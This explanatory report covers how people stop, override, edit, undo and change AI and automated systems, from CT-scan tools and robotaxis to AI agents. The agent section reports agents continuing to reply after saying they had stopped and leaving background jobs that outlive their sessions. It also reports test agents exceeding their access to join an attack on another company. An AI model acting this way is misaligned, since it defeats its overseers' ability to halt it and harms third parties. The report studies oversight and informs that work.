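# How people can intervene in AI systems: stopping, overriding, editing and changing them, and the control each requires

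## What counts as an intervention

Human intervention in an AI system is any action by a person that changes what the system is doing, what it has produced, or how it will behave later. The system's overseer is the person whose job is to watch it and intervene when necessary. An overseer's five main options are to stop the system, override an output, edit an output, undo the system's effects, or change how the system works.

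Hospitals, for example, use AI tools that analyse computed tomography (CT) scans of the head and flag those that seem to show bleeding inside the skull. Such a tool may also mark the suspect region, move the scan up the radiologist's queue, and draft wording for the report.

These tools make mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools with the radiologists of 67 medical organisations in Moscow, using 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. The tools missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, so more than one in five of their flags was wrong. The radiologists, who could consult the tools' results or ignore them, missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because the experts who decided the correct answers had access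 to both sets of conclusions. Still, the tools and the radiologists never missed the same bleed.

### Five responses to an error

Suppose the tool marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed. The radiologist can override the tool by rejecting the finding and reporting the scan as clear. In an override, the overseer discards one output or replaces it with their own decision, while the system keeps running.

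Now suppose that the bleed is real but the drafted report puts it in the wrong part of the head. The radiologist can keep the draft and correct the location before the report goes out. This is an edit, because the radiologist starts from the system's output and keeps whatever they don't change. Some hospital software has separate buttons for rejecting and editing. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an image viewer at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in which radiologists check the output of four AI tools and choose "accept", "rework" or "reject". Rejected output goes no further, and specialists correct output marked "rework" by hand.

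If the false alarms continue, the hospital can suspend the tool. This is a stop, whether it lasts an afternoon or is permanent.

Suspending the tool does not help a patient whose report went out last week. Somebody has to find the affected reports, correct them and tell the doctors who relied on them. This intervention is an undo, in which the overseer reverses effects that have already occurred or, where a doctor has already acted on the report, compensates for them. Errors can remain in finished work for some time. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (2022) describes an audit in which a commercial tool checked 2,916 head scans that radiologists had already reported and found two small bleeds that the reports had missed.

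The hospital or the tool's supplier can also change the threshold, the score at which the tool treats a scan as suspicious. This is a process change, meaning any change to inputs, rules, thresholds, instructions or the model itself that alters later outputs. It usually involves a tradeoff. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026), treating every result with less than 60 percent confidence as suspicious reduced missed bleeds by 3, to 16, but radiologists would have had to review 73 more scans, about 2.5 percent of the total.

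The options can overlap. A hospital that withdraws the tool from one group of patients has stopped it for those patients and has also changed the rule about where it runs, and either description is acceptable. The options differ more clearly in timing. An override or an edit catches one output before anyone uses it, an undo addresses what has already happened, and a process change helps only with future scans.

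### Finding out and acting

Somebody has to notice an error before anyone can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats noticing and acting as separate processes. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Monitoring means continually checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting when monitoring reveals a risk.

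Two episodes at the Mayo Clinic show why the separation is useful. Cook and colleagues track how often each of their tools runs, and for two of them the weekly count dropped to zero. A tool for brain scans had stopped receiving images because someone changed the description attached to them, and staff rewrote the routing rules. The other tool outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning. A change in the technical architecture had cut it off, an alternative model was already in use elsewhere, and the hospital retired the tool. The same signal led to a process change in one case and a permanent stop in the other, and the run count alone didn't show which response was needed.

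Gaube and colleagues join the two processes in a loop of four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, and intervene. A radiologist using the CT tool compares its flag with the images, judges that a false finding could lead to needless treatment, decides to override the flag, and changes the report. The intervention changes what there is to observe, and the loop begins again. Deciding to do nothing is also a good outcome.

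The loop runs in at least three layers, which differ mainly in what people look at and how far their actions reach:

- In the real-time layer, people halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs. The radiologist who reads the scan works here.
- In the systemic layer, people study many cases together and then recalibrate, retrain, restrict or suspend the tool. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers do this work.
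- In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. They may order retraining or withdraw a tool's certification.

One person can act in more than one layer, and information has to pass between the layers. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can override it each time and also report the pattern to the safety team. Gaube and colleagues count such a report as an intervention, since their definition includes flagging a case and escalating a decision as well as correcting an output and halting a process. That definition is generous, because a report changes nothing in the tool unless somebody acts on it.

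### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues from this that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. They need self-control, so that they can decide on a course of action and follow it through. They also need fitting intentions, which means they must want to do the job properly. On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

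The CT tool shows how an intervention fails when any one of them is missing. Some of the evidence comes from *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026), a survey of 65 radiologists in a practice that reads scans remotely.

A person lacks causal power when they have no working control to use. A radiologist may be sure that the threshold is wrong but have no means of changing it. According to *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), manufacturers often provide no option to customise the thresholds they set for chest X-ray tools. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. In the survey, one radiologist wrote "Please remove AI completely." The radiologists could disregard the tool on every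 scan they read, but the decision to remove it was evidently someone else's.

Epistemic access fails in less obvious ways. To reject a false flag, the radiologist has to know that it is false. A missed bleed is harder to catch, because there is no flag and the radiologist has to find the bleed unaided. When recalling reports, a hospital cannot tell whom to contact unless it has a record of which reports drew on the tool's findings. Output can also come too late. In seven of the comments that Del Gaizo and colleagues collected, radiologists complained that it was sometimes delayed or unavailable when they needed it. Once the radiologist has signed the report, they can only undo an error in it.

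A person can have the power and knowledge to intervene and still fail to act. Sterz and colleagues say this can happen because of severe lack of sleep or work so dull that the mind wanders. At the end of a night shift, a radiologist may click past a flag they would have questioned in the morning. In the survey, 4 of the 65 said they looked less thoroughly at scans the tool had labelled negative. This could be a lapse of attention or the start of automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own checking. The number is small, but it may be an undercount because people often don't notice their own inattention.

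Intentions can go wrong without malice. In the same survey, 21 radiologists, about a third, said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. A radiologist who lets a doubtful finding stand to avoid blame is protecting themselves rather than the patient. The survey measured a feeling, so it does not show that anyone held back. But Sterz and colleagues describe how people who must file a report after each override, and who doubt that they could explain themselves, may leave an output alone even when they know it is wrong.

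The four conditions are conceptual analysis, and they depend heavily on how one reads words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. The conditions are also hard to apply to a hospital because they describe one person. The radiologist knows about the false alarms but cannot suspend the tool, while the clinical lead can suspend it but has not seen the scans. Until they talk to each other, neither is an effective overseer when it comes to stopping the tool.

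### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often say that a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they seldom mean quite the same thing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal distinction based on whether the process would produce a decision if the person contributed nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and their contribution is part of the decision. If it would, but the person can prevent, modify or override the result, the person is on the loop. The paper compares being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch.

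The distinction can depend on a single default setting. In a well-known scale of automation levels from 2000, there is one level at which the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next level, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider these adjacent levels different in kind, because if the person does nothing, the action is blocked at the first level but goes ahead at the second.

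A radiologist who must sign every CT report is in the loop for the diagnosis, because no report can go out without the signature. The same radiologist is on the loop for the order of the queue if the tool rearranges it without waiting for approval. The label describes a person's part in a particular decision, so it means little unless that decision is specified. It also doesn't guarantee careful review. A compulsory signature still controls whether a report goes out even when the signer reads nothing, and Baum and Laux hold that such a person is in the loop but is not an overseer. They see oversight as always a corrective role, which requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene, and they read Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which demands effective oversight of high-risk systems, the same way. One person may hold both roles, but someone who helps to run a process has less critical distance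 from it.

Removing the requirement that a person approve each output changes how people discover errors. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers tools that would report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved. Hospitals would then lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readings. One remedy is for radiologists to report a random selection of the X-rays that the tool classified as normal. Those radiologists would be on the loop, checking a process that runs without them.

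Interventions also differ in timing. Baum and Laux distinguish people who can correct a system as it operates, people who review it afterwards and adjust it, and people who set limits in advance and revise them with experience. Only the first group can change the decision at hand. A hospital that changes the CT threshold after a monthly audit is intervening, but too late for the patient whose scan exposed the problem.

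### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025) classify interventions differently in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers policy, governance and what people do after the fact, with the aim of detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid them. "Supervision" covers both control and oversight. For example, rejecting a false finding before the report goes out is control, while recalling the report afterwards is oversight. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also requires control at some point, because detecting a failure does not stop it.

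Manheim and Homewood class the human in the loop as part of control and the human on the loop as part of "active oversight", which takes place in real time, but they concede that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector. If the line is the system, the inspector oversees it from outside and removes its faulty products. If the system includes both the line and the inspector, the inspector is in the loop and is part of its control. A CT tool and its radiologist can be described in the same two ways. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, and ask only that the organisation state plainly what the human is there to do and how. This seems right, although it means that one cannot tell from their labels alone whether a given hospital has control of its tool.

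These authors use the same terms differently. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as half of oversight, while Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring system performance as an additional duty that an overseer may have, outside oversight proper. "Control" can mean preventive operation, as in Manheim and Homewood, or an overseer's access, authority, knowledge and time for acting on a system. Hospital staff use "human-in-the-loop" even more loosely. Cook and colleagues apply it both to radiologists who accept or reject an output and to staff who file a ticket when they find an error. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a person who files a ticket about an output already in use is not in the loop for that output.

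## Stopping a system and reaching a safe state

A hospital that suspends its CT tool loses fairly little, because the scans go back into an ordinary queue and radiologists read them as they did before. Other systems are harder to switch off because they keep something steady while they run, such as a heavy load, the pressure in a tank or the distance to the car in front. When one of these systems stops, something else has to take over that job.

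A stop halts a system and can take several forms. A pause leaves the system ready to carry on. An emergency stop halts the system as fast as is safe, to avert harm that has begun or is about to begin. Withdrawal from service removes a system, or every copy of it, from use until somebody decides it may return. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew the Boeing 737 MAX from service. The order took effect immediately, but Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", since an airliner cannot halt safely in mid-flight.

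A halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm and halting it creates no new danger. The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state", through a stop button or something similar. Perez, a law professor who studies how legal systems have dealt with halting dangerous machines, objects that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state.

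A system can be off and still be dangerous, as an accident in Quebec showed in July 2013. One night, a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air pressure leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on what must hold a stopped train in place.

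### The three stop categories

Designers of industrial machines have a standard vocabulary for this problem. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, gives the three categories as follows:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.
- A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then cuts the power.
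- A category 2 stop brings the robot to rest along its planned path and leaves the power on.

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an "uncontrolled stop". It cuts the power, so the motors can't brake. A heavy part may coast until friction or a mechanical brake stops it, and an electromagnet drops whatever it was carrying. A category 1 stop avoids this by using the motors to slow the machine down. But the control system has to keep working while the machine slows, and it may be what has failed. Schneider Electric therefore leaves the choice to a risk assessment of each machine.

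Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for emergencies. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also permits category 0. It does not permit category 2, because a machine that still has power can move again.

That ability to move again also makes category 2 useful for robots that share a floor with people, a use described by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. When a sensor detects somebody in the robot's space, the robot halts and the safety system monitors the standstill. Once the space is clear, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a button, which saves time and wear. This arrangement depends on reliable detection. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was stationary but in automatic mode. The worker may well have thought it was off. The clean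 reflector restored the signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA does not give the stop category, but it lists insufficient safeguarding and a failure to consider locking off the power among the possible causes.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes similar distinctions. A normal stop ends by cutting the energy supply to the moving parts. An "operational stop" leaves the supply on, and the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The stop must also halt connected equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

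Under the same regulation, a machine that loses power or its network connection must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or fail to carry out a stop command it has already received. Some machines don't need an emergency stop because it would not reduce the risk. When a machine has one, it must serve as a backup to other safeguards rather than replace them.

### What a stop demands of the person who makes it

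These rules describe the machine, but the person at the control also needs something, and how much depends on the technology. Perez compares three older kinds of stop and adds stopping AI agents as a fourth, because the agents may act against the stop.

An escalator's emergency button is an example of a simple stop. The danger is visible, and pressing the button usually makes the riders safer. Anyone may press it, without training, but they have to think of it and be willing to press it.

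Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before a passer-by called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes later, and transit staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. Perez, drawing on press accounts of the surveillance video, adds that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

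In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the riders had causal power because a working button was within reach. What they lacked is less clear. The two who pulled at him evidently wanted to help, so indifference is not the full explanation. They may not have known about the button, or may not have thought of it under stress. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note the buttons at the top and bottom of an escalator as they approach it, which at least lets them look for the buttons before an emergency.

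After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator trapped a second person. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the rider ahead pressed the emergency stop, and the trapped person had only a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The authority praised the rider and, in a statement quoted in Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026), repeated that "any member of the public" can stop an escalator. The campaign may explain the better outcome, but so may the fact that in July somebody was standing right in front of the person who fell. Two accidents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

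Publicizing an emergency stop can also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. An emergency stop halts the steps at once, while the "glide stop" used for ordinary halts slows them over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The authority put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

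Trained people, like untrained bystanders, sometimes fail to act. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in sequence because it contains material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can release it. Engineers fix the order of the steps in advance. They also install automatic systems that bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, losing power or signal has the same effect, so a dead wire shuts the plant down instead of leaving it running without protection.

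Here the person needs training, a written procedure and a correct reading of the instruments. In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, misinterpreted alarms that indicated high pressure inside the equipment. They had the means to shut down, but they blamed a familiar problem with condensate, mostly water, collecting in the vent pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

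On a railway, a train that halts becomes an obstacle for the train behind it. Perez calls this a networked stop, and whoever stops one train must inform others. In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail along the way. The next train's wheels would set off the charges, and its driver then had to stop. The driver also had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

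Passengers have less control in this network than the alarm handle may suggest. On modern carriages the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely. This is sensible, but it may not seem so from inside the carriage. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke from an electrical fault filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it, and climbing onto the track to get to safety put them in more danger.

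### Robotaxis

Two episodes in San Francisco suggest that a driverless taxi needs more than the simple kind of stop, even though it can brake and stand still.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. When it suspended Cruise's permits, the California Department of Motor Vehicles said the taxi had then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet (six metres) and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

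The taxi was empty, and it made the second movement automatically. Cruise later commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software therefore pulled the car over to reach a safe state, which makes sense after a minor side impact because a car standing in a traffic lane risks another crash. With a person under the car, the only safe option was to stay still.

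Under the Machinery Regulation, the remote supervisor of an autonomous machine that moves about a site may stop it, start it, or move it "to a safe position and a safe state", but only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera. The rule would be hard to apply to a driverless taxi in traffic, where waiting for a remote supervisor can itself be dangerous. But it reflects the fact that moving a halted machine is a new decision, which requires checking the area again.

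After the collision, California also suspended Cruise's driverless taxi service in the state on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. A recall does not always require stopping the system. Perez notes that when the federal regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the remedy was an over-the-air software update, and every car stayed on the road.

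In the other episode, cars stopped when they should have kept moving. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. This account comes from Waymo itself, which had an obvious interest in how the episode was presented.

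For a single car at a dead traffic light, waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution. When a fleet does it across a city, the waiting cars block one another and everyone else, including fire engines. Stopping was therefore a problem for the whole fleet, and it depended on a group of people who could answer only so many requests at a time. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, much as a chemical plant is shut down in sequence.

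### Knight Capital

Stopping trading software can take a long time and leave serious problems to resolve afterwards, even though the software has no moving parts that could injure anyone. Both happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. The details come from the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm in October 2013.

Before trading began on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new code in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, but a technician left the new code off one, which still had an obsolete function. The new code reused a marker that had once switched that function on, so when customers' orders arrived with the marker, the eighth server ran the old function. It kept sending out orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

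The program turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders in about 45 minutes. Those orders resulted in more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

During those minutes the staff searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Their guess was understandable, since the new code was the obvious thing that had changed. But they were attempting a process change, which requires the right diagnosis, while a stop would have required none. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. It also found that Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails referring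 to the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares, which must be bought back later.) The program had stopped, but Knight could still lose money whenever the prices of those shares moved. To reach a safe state, it had to get rid of the positions, which meant undoing what the program had done.

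Since January 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client each order came from, so that the person using the function knows what they are cancelling. The function would have had limits in Knight's case, because it cannot reverse trades, and a program that keeps sending orders will soon replace the cancelled ones unless the firm blocks new orders too.

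American regulators emphasize prevention more. The SEC's market access rule, which was already in force in 2012, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight's controls did not meet this requirement and fined the firm $12 million. Automatic limits are useful because they can block orders before anyone understands what is going on.

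### Interruptions that end by themselves

Knight's staff needed to halt the program and keep it halted. In other situations the greater danger is that a system stays off for too long. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, discusses the brake assistant in trucks, which brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. If a car joining the motorway pulls in close ahead of the truck, the assistant brakes when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off. Occasionally they forget to switch it on again.

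Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time. The assistant stays active in the background, then resumes when the time is up and signals this to the driver. The driver can pass the slip road without unwanted braking and doesn't have to remember to turn the assistant back on. An emergency stop, by contrast, ends the process completely and may require an awkward restart, which is one reason people avoid using it. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for temporary measures like the button, so an emergency stop does not count as one.

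Emergency stops on machinery follow the opposite rule, under which releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine. Someone who presses the emergency stop on a press or a saw may have a hand in it, so the machine must stay off until a person has checked it. Turning off the brake assistant exposes people to harm, so it should come back on if nobody remembers to reactivate it. A designer therefore has to consider what will happen if the person who stopped the system forgets about it.

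A pause that ends by itself also needs a sound criterion for when to end. In another of Herrmann's examples, a driver halts a car's automatic parking because a group of small children is approaching, waits until they have passed, and then lets the car continue. A timer would be a poor substitute for the driver, because it could restart the car before the children have passed. A signal that the path is clear can also be inadequate. The worker who cleaned the robot's sensor was injured because such a signal was enough to set the robot moving. A timer is less risky for the brake assistant, because at worst it brings back the unwanted braking a little early.

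Herrmann proposes the button but does not count how often drivers forget to switch the assistant back on or test whether the button would help. He notes that no empirical studies have established what such controls require. Because the button is convenient, drivers might pause the assistant more often than they would otherwise switch it off, and the truck could then spend more time unprotected in total. Herrmann suggests recording the interruptions to address this. If drivers press the button at every slip road, the assistant needs changing, for instance to suspend its braking there and give a warning signal in the cab.

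## Stopping an AI agent and undoing what it has done

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. Its two main parts are a language model, which only produces text, and a program that reads the text. When the text contains a request to use a tool, for instance to send an email or delete a file, the program carries out the request and gives the result back to the model. The model then produces more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

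This division matters a great deal for stopping an agent, as Perez explains. When a model writes a request to send an email, the email goes out only if the program sends it. To do that, the program needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to an account or service. The program is ordinary software, so somebody can stop the email with ordinary measures, such as revoking the credentials, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. In a real agent, "the program" is usually several pieces of software, including one that drives the model and others that connect it to each tool.

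An agent can announce that it is stopping and still carry on. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner who had set it up and controlled it. One researcher complained that an agent named Ash had mentioned them in a public post, and pressed it for one concession after another until it agreed to leave the chat server. Ash wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to mute incoming messages or halt its own processing, so the program kept passing messages to the model and the model kept replying.

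### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six sites where people can halt a running agent, but halting it at any one of them stops it only partially. In the table below, the provider is the company that supplies the model and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent.

| Site | What stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New text, and so new requests | Requests the program has already received | Provider |
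| The interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | The program, which may retry, switch tools or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program | The model; the program too, if it starts again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model's answers to requests | The program, with tool requests already under way | Provider |
| The processors | Computing that needs the withheld chips | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
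| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Electricity company or data centre |

A deployer with one misbehaving agent will usually intervene at the tools or the program's server, because it can reach those. The model runs on another company's servers, which normally serve many customers, so a halt there can affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

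Cutting the power to stop an agent can corrupt the logs that people need to find out what it did. Some researchers have proposed chips that work only while somebody keeps renewing a licence key, so the system would stop by default instead of running until someone stopped it. Perez notes that such a scheme would still depend on who decides whether to renew the key and on what evidence.

An agent can start processes that keep running without the model, and these are easy to overlook. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep checking a file for changes. Ash wrote two small scripts that ran in the background with no end condition, and reported "Setup Complete!" If the provider had cut off the model at that point, the scripts would have kept running on the owner's server. In another test, the researchers told two agents to reply to each other's messages.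 The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and one of the agents also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. To stop an agent's work completely, an overseer has to search for any such processes and end each one.

Overseers can also stop an agent without good reason. Before those tests, an owner with full control of the server saw two agents answering each other, mistook the exchange for an endless loop and shut one of them down in a panic. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

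Perez acknowledges that his list is not exhaustive. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closing the shared store would have been a way to intervene that is not on Perez's list. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A target can thus protect itself without controlling any of the six sites, but it cannot switch the agents off.

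### Halting an agent that is paying invoices

Suppose a company's agent is paying 40 invoices. For each one, it submits a payment to the bank, marks the invoice as paid in the accounts and emails the supplier. The bank sends payments at noon and five o'clock. At two, a bookkeeper notices that a colleague paid all 40 by hand last week and forgot to record it. Ten of the agent's payments have left the bank, seven are waiting for the five o'clock run, and 23 invoices are untouched. The agent has just submitted the seventeenth payment but has not yet marked that invoice as paid.

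The bookkeeper could type "stop" into the chat window. This may work, but only if the program delivers the message and the model acts on it. The company could also ask the provider to cut off the model, which would prevent any request for an eighteenth payment. But reaching someone at the provider would take time, and the seven waiting payments would still go out.

Revoking the program's access to the bank is quicker and blocks new payments whatever the model produces. But the program may keep retrying, or the model may output a request to pay another way, such as with a company credit card whose details are in the files. Revoking access also doesn't stop the seven waiting payments, because the bank has already accepted them.

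Shutting down the program's server ends the retries and the search for other routes. It also interrupts the agent between two steps, so the bank has the seventeenth payment while the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. If somebody restarts the agent, it may read the accounts and pay that invoice again. Engineers commonly guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the bank can recognise and refuse a repeat.

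The bookkeeper should therefore revoke the agent's access to the bank first, because that is where the harm is growing, and then stop the program and any scheduled jobs it has left behind. After that, somebody has to ask the bank to cancel the seven waiting payments before five o'clock. The logs must be kept throughout, because they show which payments the agent submitted. The agent is close to a safe state only after these steps, and even then ten suppliers still have money they were not owed.

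### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An overseer may want to hurry or correct an agent instead of ending its work. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone interrupts that reasoning. They recorded how long each model reasoned about a problem, then cut the reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 percent of that length, inserted an interruption, and checked the final answer. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming.

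In one kind of interruption, the model had to stop reasoning and answer at once. Its answers were generally more accurate the later it was interrupted, so unfinished reasoning still had some value. But on harder problems, a model interrupted early often kept reasoning inside its answer, which Wu and colleagues call "reasoning leakage". The answer could grow to ten times its normal length, and in programming tasks the reasoning appeared as comments in the code. Interrupting a model to save time or money may therefore save less than expected.

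The second kind was a request to answer faster. It did little harm on easy problems, but on competition mathematics and programming it reduced accuracy by up to 30 percent. Most of the new errors came from what Wu and colleagues call "panic", in which the model abandons its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. When the request came late, at the 90 percent point, models sometimes produced more text than if nobody had interrupted them, because they spent extra words responding to it.

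New information reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60 percent. Wu and colleagues altered each problem and then sent the model a correction partway through. In one programming task, for example, the correction changed the judges' lowest score from 0 to 1. Accuracy generally fell further when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem. This "self-doubt" accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors when the correction came 30 percent of the way through, although the GPT-OSS models showed very little of it.

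After the correction, the researchers added a short passage, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the competition questions, but models remained fragile on programming tasks. When the added passage worked, correcting the model midway usually took less computing than starting again. However, the model had not actually checked where the update came from, so the same passage would presumably make a false update more persuasive too.

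These results come mainly from models that anyone can download and run. The companies that sell the leading commercial models don't let customers interrupt the reasoning, so a deployer that rents such a model lacks this form of control. The tests also used single questions rather than long tasks with tools. Wu and colleagues expect agents to have the same problems but have not tested this. The bookkeeper who tells a running agent to skip certain invoices would still be wise to check that the next few payments leave them out.

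### Stop commands from the wrong person

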